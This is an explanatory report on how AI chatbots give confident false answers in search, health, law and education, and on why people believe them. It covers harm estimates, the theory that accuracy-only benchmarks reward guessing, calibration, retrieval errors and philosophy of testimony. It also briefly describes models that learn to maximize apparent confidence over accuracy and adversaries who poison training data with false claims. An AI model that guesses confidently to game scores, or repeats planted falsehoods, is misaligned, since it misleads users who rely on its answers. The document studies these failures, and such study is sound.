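# Harm from confident false answers by AI systems in search, health, law and education

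## What the claim of harm says and what would show it

AI systems that answer questions in ordinary language sometimes give false answers, usually in the same confident tone as true ones. Here, a false answer means one stated as fact that is untrue or misleads by leaving out something essential. People use these systems to search the web, ask about symptoms, get help with legal problems and do homework. The claim of harm is that some people believe a false answer, act on it and end up worse off. They may lose money, damage their health, lose a court case or misunderstand a school subject.

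In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review guided by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that AI failures have already caused real harm, "from fabricated legal citations to medical misdiagnoses". They grant that human professionals also make mistakes, but they worry more about AI failures because these are new, hard to predict and could occur on a very large scale, and because users tend to trust output that sounds confident.

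### The systems and their errors

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict which word is likely to come next. Magnus (2025) explains in *On trusting chatbots* that these predictions, strung together, form sentences, paragraphs and longer texts. A chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, is a product built around a language model. The user types a question, and the program generates a reply that also depends on the conversation so far.

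On its own, a language model can draw only on what it learned in training. With retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short, the system first fetches documents from the web or a database, and the model then writes its answer from them. AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results, work this way. Google's *AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search* (2025) describes a customized Gemini model that runs alongside the company's ranking systems and links to web pages to support the summary. Google counted more than 1.5 billion users of the feature. Google decides which searches get an overview, and users cannot switch the feature off, though they can filter their results to show only plain links. Google's help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, says that overviews "can and will make mistakes".

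Such mistakes are usually called hallucinations, a term that writers use more or less broadly. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) applies it to any inaccurate or misleading information that an AI system generates. It is more useful to limit the term to false answers that the model made up, as opposed to those it copied from a wrong source. Soon after Google opened AI Overviews to all US users in May 2024, one overview advised people to eat a rock a day, and another recommended glue for pizza. According to AARP's *Can I Trust Google's AI Search Results?*, the first piece of advice came from the humor site The Onion and the second from an old Reddit post. In a blog post that month, *AI Overviews*, Google conceded that there had been "odd and erroneous overviews" and added that many of the screenshots being shared were fake.

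The system had found both the rock and the glue on the web, so neither was a hallucination in the narrow sense. Retrieval reduces invention but can introduce other people's errors and jokes. Google states that AI Overviews generally do not hallucinate in the way other systems might. That could be true even if readers are still getting false answers.

### The presumption of sincerity

Suppose a woman with a new prescription asks a pharmacist whether she can take her usual painkiller with it. The pharmacist says yes, and she takes both without looking into his training or asking for a reference. She assumes that he means what he says and has some reason for saying it. This default is the presumption of sincerity, and people make it throughout the day. Magnus gives the example of a student who mentions being from Vermont. Magnus believes it without a thought, presupposing that the student knows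 and is being sincere. An article in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, sets out one theory of testimony in which a speaker who tells someone a fact also takes on some responsibility for its truth.

If she types the same question into a chatbot and gets the same yes, the answer looks like the pharmacist's but gives her less reason to believe it. A pharmacist in doubt would probably say so, look it up, or ask what else she takes. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, observe that chatbot answers rarely indicate how confident users should be in them, and that the warnings appear in notices users easily miss. The harm depends on whether people trust chatbots, not on whether anyone can properly trust a machine, which philosophers dispute.

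### False answers and disinformation

The harm discussed here occurs when someone asks an honest question and gets a false answer, though neither they nor the company intended any deception. Disinformation is a different problem, in which someone uses AI to deceive others deliberately, more cheaply or more persuasively. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) puts the harm done when people believe a model's false output, in medicine or law for instance, in one class, and personalised disinformation campaigns in another, called malicious uses. Bengio and colleagues likewise treat false answers as malfunctions and deliberate manipulation as misuse.

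The two kinds of harm need different evidence. For example, a count of fake news articles written with AI does not measure how often a chatbot misleads someone asking about a rash.

Data poisoning is one borderline case. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes adversaries who publish false claims on websites so that models will absorb them in training. The adversaries intend to deceive, but the user asks an honest question and receives the product's ordinary answer. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a collection of published risk classifications, quotes a rule that misinformation harms are those that arise "without malicious intent of the user". By that rule, a poisoned answer belongs with the false answers.

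### From answer to loss

For a false answer from an AI system to do harm, a person usually has to believe it and then act on it, and the action has to cause a loss, either to that person or to someone else, such as a lawyer's client or a patient's child. Any of these steps may not happen. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a video of a cat scuba diving, which is false but harmless because hardly anyone would believe it. A lawyer may look up a citation before filing it. Someone may believe a wrong date for a battle all their life and never use it. In education, a false belief about the subject is already a loss to the student, even if the student never acts on it.

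Multiplying along the chain gives the expected harm. The added harm from the AI system is that figure minus the harm the same people would have suffered with their comparison source, which is whatever they would have used without the system (ordinary web search, a doctor, or nothing).

H = (N × f × b × a × L) − (N × f₀ × b₀ × a₀ × L₀)

- N is the number of answers given.
- f is the share of answers that are false.
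- b is the share of those false answers that people believe.
- a is the share of the believed false answers that people act on.
- L is the average loss when someone does act on one.
- The symbols with a zero stand for the same quantities with the comparison source.

Each share is a fraction of only the cases that remain after the previous step. So b is the rate at which people believe *false* answers, which a survey about trust in chatbots generally cannot measure. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment in which people searched for information with a chatbot's help, trust in chatbots helped people answer correctly when the chatbot was right. When it was wrong, each additional unit of trust on the study's measure went with roughly 30 percent lower odds of answering correctly.

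The error rate alone is a poor measure of harm, as an invented example shows. Two chatbots each give a million answers a year. One answers questions about medicine doses and is wrong 1 percent of the time. The other answers film trivia and is wrong 30 percent of the time. The first is compared with a printed leaflet that misleads 0.4 percent of its readers about doses, and the second with a fan forum that is wrong about films 20 percent of the time. People are as likely to believe and act on an error from each source as on one from the matching chatbot, and their average loss is the same.

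| Invented figures | Medicine doses | Film trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given (N) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share false (f) | 1% | 30% |
| Share of false answers believed (b) | 50% | 50% |
| Share of those acted on (a) | 20% | 1% |
| False answers acted on | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Average loss (L) | $500 | $2 |
| Loss through the chatbot | $500,000 | $3,000 |
| Loss through the comparison source | $200,000 | $2,000 |
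| Expected harm (H) | $300,000 | $1,000 |

The trivia chatbot is wrong thirty times as often as the dose chatbot but does one three-hundredth of the harm. The result also depends on the source used for comparison. If the people asking about doses had no leaflet and would otherwise have guessed, and if 3 percent of the guesses were wrong, the comparison loss would be $1.5 million. The dose chatbot, still with 1 percent of errors, would then have prevented $1 million of harm.

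The sources people would use without a chatbot vary just as much. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) considers ASHAs, community health workers in India, who consult a chatbot in their work. An ASHA who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training, her supervisors and her peers, so the chatbot has at worst added nothing. If she acts on a wrong answer, she may give the wrong dose. Acting on a wrong answer is the worse error only when those other sources are decent. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, point out that where clinicians are scarce, a model's advice more often replaces professional care than adds to it. People also ask chatbots some questions they would never have asked anyone else, because, as DeVerna and colleagues note, they can ask at any hour and without embarrassment. For those questions, the chatbot's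 answer should be compared with what the person would have done on a guess or out of habit.

The formula leaves out the good that true answers do, so a positive H does not mean that people would be better off without the system. Harm can also grow while the error rate falls. Bengio and colleagues report that hallucinations have generally become less likely, but if f halves while the number of answers triples, and nothing else changes, the chatbot's side of the formula grows by half.

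Wachter and colleagues make a stronger claim, which doesn't fit the formula well. They think the main danger is what they call careless speech, rather than obvious hallucinations. Careless speech consists of small inaccuracies, oversimplifications and biased answers, delivered in a confident tone, that slowly degrade a society's knowledge and make it more uniform. This can happen without any one person suffering a noticeable loss. They concede that the damage is hard to measure. That is a real weakness in the argument, but also a reason for concern, because without measurements nobody can rule the harm out. Weidinger and colleagues suggest tracking effects such as changes in public trust in information across whole populations, though these can be measured only after a system has been in wide use for some time.

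### Which evidence measures which link

Surveys and usage records provide evidence about N. They show how many people ask questions, what they ask about and how often. Surveys can also record what people say they believed or did, but these self-reports can't be used to distinguish true answers from false ones unless someone checks the answers.

Accuracy tests measure f by putting set questions to a system and grading its answers, with no real user involved. Weidinger and colleagues regard such tests as an early indicator of harm but insufficient alone, because whether an error hurts anyone depends on who uses the system and for what. An answer that is sound for one person can mislead another. For example, advice to fast may be harmless to a healthy adult but dangerous to someone with an ulcer.

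Roy Chowdhury and Garimella came closer to real use by grading 15,555 health conversations from ChatGPT histories donated by 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A second AI model judged the likelihood and severity of harm from each reply and the adequacy of its safeguards, then gave it a safety score from 1 to 7. Roughly one conversation in five contained a reply scoring 3 or lower, which the researchers classed as high-risk. When the model was also given a profile of what each user had disclosed in earlier conversations, it rated about a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe as unsafe for that user. The researchers treat these scores as measures of risk, not of realized harm. The grader was a language model, not a clinician, and a transcript seldom shows whether the person followed the advice or fell ill.

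Experiments measure b and a by giving participants true and false answers, ideally at random, and recording what they then believe or choose. To measure the terms for the comparison source as well, an experiment needs a control group that uses a search engine or nothing. Most experiments end with a choice on a screen, because it would be unethical to let a participant take the wrong dose.

Court records and case reports document L, often in detail, but they may omit the earlier links. DeVerna and colleagues recount the case of a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide and went to hospital with bromide poisoning. His physicians could not retrieve the conversation, so the wording of ChatGPT's answer is unknown.

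Case reports also miss an unknown number of losses. Harmful drugs generate adverse-event reports, and doctors record their advice in patients' charts, but as DeVerna and colleagues point out, a chatbot conversation is normally visible only to the company that runs the model. A patient whom a chatbot wrongly reassured may never connect a late diagnosis with that conversation. Invented legal cases are easier to detect because they appear in court filings, where the judge and the opposing lawyer can look them up. A longer list of legal incidents than medical ones is therefore weak evidence that AI does more harm in law.

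## Why language models state false things with confidence

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a widely discussed explanation of confident false answers in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

Kalai and colleagues trace confident false answers to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate an enormous body of text. In post-training, the company adjusts this base model to follow instructions and make fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces false statements even when the training text contains none, and that post-training fails to remove them because developers score models in a way that rewards guessing.

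### From judging statements to writing them

The argument about pretraining compares writing a statement with sorting statements into valid ones and errors. In the sorting task, called Is-It-Valid, half the test items are valid statements drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do the sorting because it assigns a probability to every piece of text. A statement counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above a cutoff of 1 divided by the number of possible errors.

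They then prove that a model that sorts badly must also write badly:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model writes an error.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that it sorts wrongly.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid statements and possible errors.
- δ (delta) compares two totals for the statements above the cutoff: the probability the model gives them and the probability they have in the training source. It is the difference between the two.

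If a model misclassifies 10 percent of the items and the last two terms are small, at least about 20 percent of what it writes will be wrong.

The factor of 2 comes from the make-up of the test. Each error that the model rates above the cutoff makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|E|. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate in writing as to its error rate in sorting. The model can also sort wrongly by rating valid statements below the cutoff. If δ is small, the model gives statements below the cutoff about as much total probability as the training source does. The few valid statements among them account for very little of the model's share, so most of it goes to errors.

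A model can make no errors despite the bound if it always writes "I don't know" or only recites error-free training documents. But such a model imitates its training source poorly, and pretraining optimizes for imitation. Pretraining also pushes δ toward zero, because when δ is large, scaling the model's probabilities up or down would improve its training score. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, claims made with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. A base model that never made errors would therefore have to be badly calibrated.

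### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn spelling from many examples because spelling follows patterns, but it cannot infer a person's birthday from their name, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear once, say in a single obituary, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

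The share of facts that appear only once in a language model's training text can help predict its errors about facts that never appear there. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher records 1,000 sightings, and 200 of them are of species she saw only once. Turing's estimate of the chance that her next bird will be a species she hasn't recorded is 200 in 1,000, or 20 percent. By the same reasoning, a training text with many facts that appear only once is missing many other facts.

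The full bound subtracts some corrections:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the share of one-off facts, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. The bound holds with at least 99 percent probability. With sr at 20 percent, 364 wrong dates per question and 100 million training examples, the lower bound is about 18 percent minus δ.

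The bound explains why models seldom get national capitals wrong, since those appear often in the training text. It explains fabricated citations less well, because publications also tend to appear repeatedly, on web pages, in CVs and in other people's references, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of the theory, and suggest that the cause is different because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Some simple errors also occur because a model represents text poorly. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because language models process text in chunks of several letters. Models can also repeat falsehoods from their training text.

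### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" about the obituary birthdays. But developers choose methods and models partly by their scores on standard tests, called benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. On the tenth, WildBench, "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer that contained hallucinations.

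Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p for answering and 0 for declining, so it should answer however small p is. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that this incentive is clearest in multiple choice, where even a blind guess may be right. On open questions, guessing improves the expected score only if the model has some relevant information.

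Now let a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. The expected score for answering becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering beats declining when the expected score, p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, or p − pt > t − pt, which simplifies to p > t. So the model should answer only when its confidence, p, exceeds t.

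With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) A model that is 60 percent sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should decline. If a wrong answer costs 1 point or nothing, the same model does better to answer:

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
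| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Decline |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Decline |

Kalai and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6 percent right and 76.8 percent wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent right and only 20.8 percent wrong, because it declined to answer most of the questions. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, it would score about −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

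The researchers also tested a remedy on four leading models of early 2026. Each model answered every question twice and declined if its two answers disagreed. This cut the wrong answers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 28 to 9 percent, but it also lowered the model's accuracy from 71 to 61 percent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the remedy. When each question stated the scoring rule, including the penalty for a wrong answer, the remedy improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. Without the remedy, all four still scored below zero when the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by declining every question.

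### Internal confidence and confident wording

The probabilities a model gives its answers can indicate how likely they are to be right, even when its wording does not. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model's probabilities at first closely matched how often its answers were right. The match was worse after post-training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred outputs. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites further evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

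The words language models use to express confidence don't reliably match their accuracy. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) examined five commercial models and found gaps of up to 44 percent between expressed confidence and accuracy. Some models used words such as "certainly" and "possibly" in ways that matched how often they were right, while others sounded more confident when they were wrong.

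Training on human ratings may be part of the reason. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. A rater who can't check a date may still prefer the answer that sounds better informed. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how models can learn to maximize apparent confidence and fluency instead of accuracy. Replacing the human with an AI judge doesn't necessarily help, because such judges tend to favor long answers and sometimes mark fluent errors as correct. But training on ratings can also make models more truthful, and Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which it reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories in models' answers.

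A model's confidence may not separate its false answers from its true ones, so having it admit doubt may not be enough to prevent errors. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, distinguish calibration from discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 60 percent of the time and reports 60 percent confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which answers to withhold. They simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25 percent error rate and discrimination typical of published results. To reduce its error rate to 5 percent, it had to withhold 52 percent of its correct answers.

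One proposal is for models to express their doubt, so that users see uncertain answers presented as guesses. This wouldn't flag errors about which the model is internally confident. It also helps only if the wording varies with the model's real uncertainty, since users can't tell which answers to doubt if every answer carries a warning.

### What retrieval changes

With retrieval, a system can look up rare facts that the model didn't learn in training, such as a person's birthday given in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues accept that retrieval reduces hallucinations, but point out that accuracy scoring still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing useful. Searching also doesn't necessarily prevent counting errors.

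Retrieval also introduces errors. The system may choose the wrong source, such as last year's page for a question about this year's tax deadline. Or it may find the right source and misread it, for example by telling everyone to take two tablets when the leaflet allows people with kidney disease only one. A fetched page may also contradict what the model learned in training. According to Yona and colleagues, current search systems weigh the two poorly because they have little awareness of their own uncertainty.

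AI systems can repeat satire as fact because a joke on a web page can look like any other statement about the subject. Judged only by relevance, The Onion's page about eating rocks was a good match for the question of how many rocks to eat. People can also plant false text, as happened with an invented disease called bixonimania.

These errors call for different checks. An answer is grounded if its cited sources support what it says. The answer about the tablets is not grounded, and a reader can see the error by opening the leaflet. The advice to eat rocks was grounded, but its source was The Onion, a satirical publication. Comparing an answer with its citation will not expose satire, an outdated page or planted text, so the reader also has to judge whether the source is reliable.

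### Objections to the theory

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that the underlying cause is the transformer, the network design used in current language models, rather than incentives. In their view, a transformer learns which words go together, not what is true, and produces something plausible where it had little training text to learn from. It has to output something and has no internal means of withholding an answer. Their remedy is the Licensing Oracle, an outside program that checks claims against a structured store of facts and blocks those that fail. They report that it prevented all false answers in their tests.

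The claim about holding back goes too far. "I don't know" is also an output, and GPT-5-mini declined 63 percent of the SimpleQA questions. Even if declining is just another learned pattern of words triggered by context, as Ackermann and Emanuilov would reply, it reduces false answers as long as it appears more often when the model would otherwise be wrong. There is also some evidence from inside a model. Research on Anthropic's Claude, described in Better Than Good's blog post *Why AI models hallucinate*, found a circuit that makes the model decline to answer by default. Signs that a name is familiar switch the circuit off, and hallucinations can occur when the name is familiar but the facts are not. The Licensing Oracle shows that outside checking works where someone has already assembled the facts, but it doesn't show that incentives are irrelevant.

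Others argue mathematically that hallucination is inevitable, because no computable model can be right about every possible question. Kalai and colleagues reply that a model doesn't have to answer every question, and their own lower bound makes errors inevitable only for base models. A program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else. They are right, but few people would want to use such a program, and the simulation by Yona and colleagues suggests that even a much better one would have to withhold much true information.

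A narrower objection concerns what counts as true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is a statement that belongs to the source of the training documents. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would "hallucinate" whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from errors but assumes error-free training text. Kalai and colleagues reply that errors in the text would be expected to raise the model's error rate, so their lower bound should still apply.

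The weakest part of the case is the evidence that scoring causes the behavior. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but don't separate them empirically. Their experiments changed the instructions given to finished models, not the rewards used in training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It found that giving models a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. So incentives can change how often models guess, but this result doesn't show how much of the guessing in commercial chatbots comes from benchmarks.

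Even if the theory is correct, the products might not change. Wei Xing, writing on the news site ScienceAlert, argues that users want confident answers to any question and that working out whether an answer is reliable takes extra computing. Better benchmarks would not remove either obstacle. Kalai and colleagues themselves acknowledge that users rarely state how sure they need a chatbot to be, and that it is hard to set penalties that match the harm an error would do.

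### How often leading models answer wrongly now

AA-Omniscience, by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, is a test of difficult factual questions in fields that include health and law. Its net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly, so wrong answers lower the score but refusals do not. As of December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest net score on the current version, v1.1, at 67. It answered 79 percent of the questions correctly and about 12 percent incorrectly, and it declined or gave a partial answer to the remaining 9 percent or so.

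Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct. For Claude Fable 5.2, the best-scoring model, the rate is roughly 12 out of 21, so when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rates, at 4 percent. A low rate doesn't by itself make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

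Models have improved quickly on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* test. When it came out in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0, giving barely more right answers than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The top net score was 33 in spring 2026, and by September GPT-6 Astra led with 44. The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores, so easier questions can't explain the rise to 67.

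Companies' own figures can look much better, but they are hard to compare. OpenAI first reported a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra in its September 2026 launch post, then changed it to 2 percent within hours, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). It also changed the figure for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2 to 9.4 percent. OpenAI said the fixes were meant to give its best estimate of the models' performance. Neither these percentages nor the AA-Omniscience scores measure the share of false answers in everyday use, which depends on what people ask and whether the system searches the web first.

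## Why people believe what a chatbot tells them

People believe most of what other people tell them, and philosophers have argued for nearly three centuries about whether this is justified. Chatbots complicate the question because their answers read like a person's, but many of the reasons for believing a person don't clearly apply to a chatbot.

### Trust by default or trust on evidence

Suppose a traveller asks a stranger the way to her hotel, and he tells her it is three blocks down the road. Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, would have said that she may believe him, even though she knows nothing about him. He thought that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what they hear. Tyler Burge defends a modern version of this view, which Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, calls the Acceptance Principle. Under this principle,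 people are entitled to accept what someone presents to them as true, if they can understand it, unless they have stronger reasons not to. Burge argues that an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, and that rational sources tend to produce truths.

David Hume valued testimony. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, quotes him as calling reasoning from it "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than any other kind. But Hume thought a listener must have grounds for thinking the source reliable. Elizabeth Fricker, who defends this view today, worries that without such a requirement people could justifiably believe an anonymous blogger on a random website.

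C. A. J. Coady objects that hardly anyone could meet Hume's standard. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* illustrates, I may have to rely on Bill to confirm what Alice said, and on Carly to confirm that Bill is reliable. No one has time to check a fair sample of what they have heard about history, medicine and biology. Fricker avoids part of this problem by asking for evidence about the particular speaker and subject instead of about testimony in general. Your friends, for example, are probably very reliable about which music they like and less so about politics.

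Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues point out in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that both positions cause trouble for chatbot users. If Burge is right, the user seems to have some reason to believe an answer simply because it makes sense. If Hume and Fricker are right, the user needs positive evidence, but a smooth, consistent and confident answer looks like such evidence, because in a person those qualities often are evidence of knowledge.

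Burge's theory allows that someone could be entitled to believe a chatbot's false answer. On Graham's reading, default trust has to be reliable only in normal conditions, roughly those in which people acquired language by talking to other people. Listeners keep this entitlement when conditions change, as long as they have no reason to suspect the change. Most chatbot users have a reason, since they know they are using a machine, but they can't tell from this which answers are false.

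### How listeners stay on guard

The communication researcher Timothy Levine argues in his truth-default theory that people usually don't consider whether a speaker might be lying until something makes them suspicious, such as a motive to deceive, a shifty manner, a story that contradicts itself or known facts, or a warning from someone else. Levine thinks this default serves people well because most people are honest most of the time. They also lose little by not looking for lies, since people in laboratory experiments can tell lies from truths only about 54 percent of the time.

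Levine's theory is about people deceiving each other, so applying it to chatbots is an extrapolation, but it suggests why people believe chatbots' errors. A chatbot that invents a date has no visible motive for doing so and shows no nervous behavior. The remaining triggers for suspicion are contradictions, conflicts with known facts and outside warnings. Someone who asked because they didn't know the answer will have trouble noticing a conflict with the facts.

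In "Epistemic Vigilance" (2010), Dan Sperber and colleagues argue that people could not have kept benefiting from communication without ways of guarding against bad information. Listeners judge whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and how well the claim fits what they already believe. Much of this happens without conscious effort, just as people walking through a crowd trust strangers not to bump into them but stay slightly alert for careless ones.

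The disagreement between Levine and Sperber matters less for chatbots than it seems. Under either theory, a wild claim, such as the advice to eat rocks, will make most readers suspicious, but they will probably believe a plausible mistake about an unfamiliar subject from a source with no apparent reason to mislead.

The design of chatbots may make people even less wary. Heersmink and colleagues describe how ChatGPT's replies appeared word by word, as if someone were typing them, and how chatbots call themselves "I". A pause before the reply can feel like thinking. The researchers also compare an easy-to-use chatbot to a hammer, which an experienced carpenter stops noticing while concentrating on the nail. A user absorbed in a conversation may likewise stop thinking about the program that produces it. This is an argument about what using a chatbot is like, and it needs support from surveys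 of trust and experiments on confident wording.

### What default trust rests on

The philosopher Paul Grice explained conversation as a cooperative activity with rules that speakers normally follow. His rule of quality is that speakers should say only what they believe to be true and have adequate evidence for. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, shortens it to "Speak knowledgeably!" A listener who assumes that a speaker is following this rule relies on the speaker's sincerity and competence. The assumption is safer when the speaker will face consequences for breaking the rule and will normally show doubt when unable to follow it. These four reasons for trust apply to a chatbot's answer to different degrees.

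The most disputed question is whether chatbots have beliefs. Magnus says that they have none in the usual sense and so cannot be sincere, because sincerity requires that what someone says could differ from what they believe. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, think the matter is less clear. They cite an experiment by Marks and Tegmark on two models from Meta's LLaMA family, which found patterns of internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. When the researchers shifted the activity along those patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. So these models have something a little like beliefs. This would help a user only if the chatbot's answers reliably followed its internal state and that state was usually correct.

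Chatbots are plainly quite competent. Heersmink and colleagues note that GPT-4 outperformed most human test-takers on legal and medical exams, but they expect reliability to depend on how well the training text covers a subject, which users cannot see. In March 2023, ChatGPT told one of them that Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa in 1815, almost three centuries after his death. By July it gave the date as 1502. A person who can pass a medical exam would rarely make such a mistake about a famous painting, and would probably say so if they didn't know.

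The price of being wrong is much harder to find in a chatbot. *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a forum post, describes how speakers stake some of their reputation on what they assert. Others remember who was right about what, ask follow-up questions and trace a claim back to whoever first made it. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, go further and argue that nobody can assert anything unless others can sanction them for it. As Williams and Bayne set out the argument, this takes three things:

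- Other people keep track of the speaker's credibility.
- The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Users can keep track of a chatbot's credibility, and training on human ratings may make the chatbot sensitive to that credibility in a sense. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that anything is bad *for* a chatbot. They imagine a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough presses of a button for reporting inaccurate readings. The thermometer responds to criticism, but nobody would say it had been punished.

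Philip Nickel suggested in 2013 that responsibility for machine speech lies with people or companies, or with nobody. He compared the machine to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to the shop for flour. When she asks for it, she is making her father's request. Williams and Bayne reply that a general-purpose chatbot has no equivalent of the father, because no one at the company decided on the particular answer. The comparison works better where an organisation has endorsed a system's output in advance, such as a police department that lets software issue traffic fines. A chatbot company can still lose customers or face a lawsuit, which gives it a reason to reduce errors overall, but a much weaker one than a pharmacist has to get one patient's prescription right.

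Magnus writes in *LLM-generated text is not testimony* that people asked about something specialised, such as crop rotation, will generally say that they don't know, unless they particularly want to look knowledgeable. Listeners therefore learn to treat a plain answer as a sign that the speaker knows. Magnus thinks this inference fails completely with chatbots, because their wording, whether timid or confident, has no connection to the claims being made. That is too strong for recent models, some of which often decline to answer. But their stated confidence is still a poor guide to their accuracy, so an answer that expresses no doubt is weaker evidence from a chatbot than from a person.

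### Whether chatbots assert anything

Asserting something means putting it forward as true. If chatbots do this, a false answer from one is a kind of broken promise, as it is from a person. Otherwise, users are mistaken when they feel that a chatbot has *told* them something.

Williams and Bayne give three reasons for taking seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions. First, developers train chatbots to be informative, and people use them because they often are. Second, chatbots appear to switch between stating facts, telling stories, asking questions and issuing warnings. Complaints about hallucinations depend on this distinction, since people don't object to false sentences in a short story. Third, chatbots can explain a statement, defend it when challenged, and withdraw it if it is unsupported.

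Williams and Bayne list four common objections to the claim that chatbots make assertions: chatbots don't understand their words, lack beliefs and intentions, can't keep track of what their listeners think, and aren't properly subject to the norms of assertion. They accept that these objections have weight but think they show only that chatbots don't fully meet the requirements for assertion. They compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. She isn't quite asserting that she went to the zoo, but she is on the way to it. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion and place chatbots in the same middle ground, though for different reasons. Neri Marsili, in a talk abstract published by the NOVA Institute of Philosophy, similarly proposes that chatbots assert in some senses of the word and not in others.

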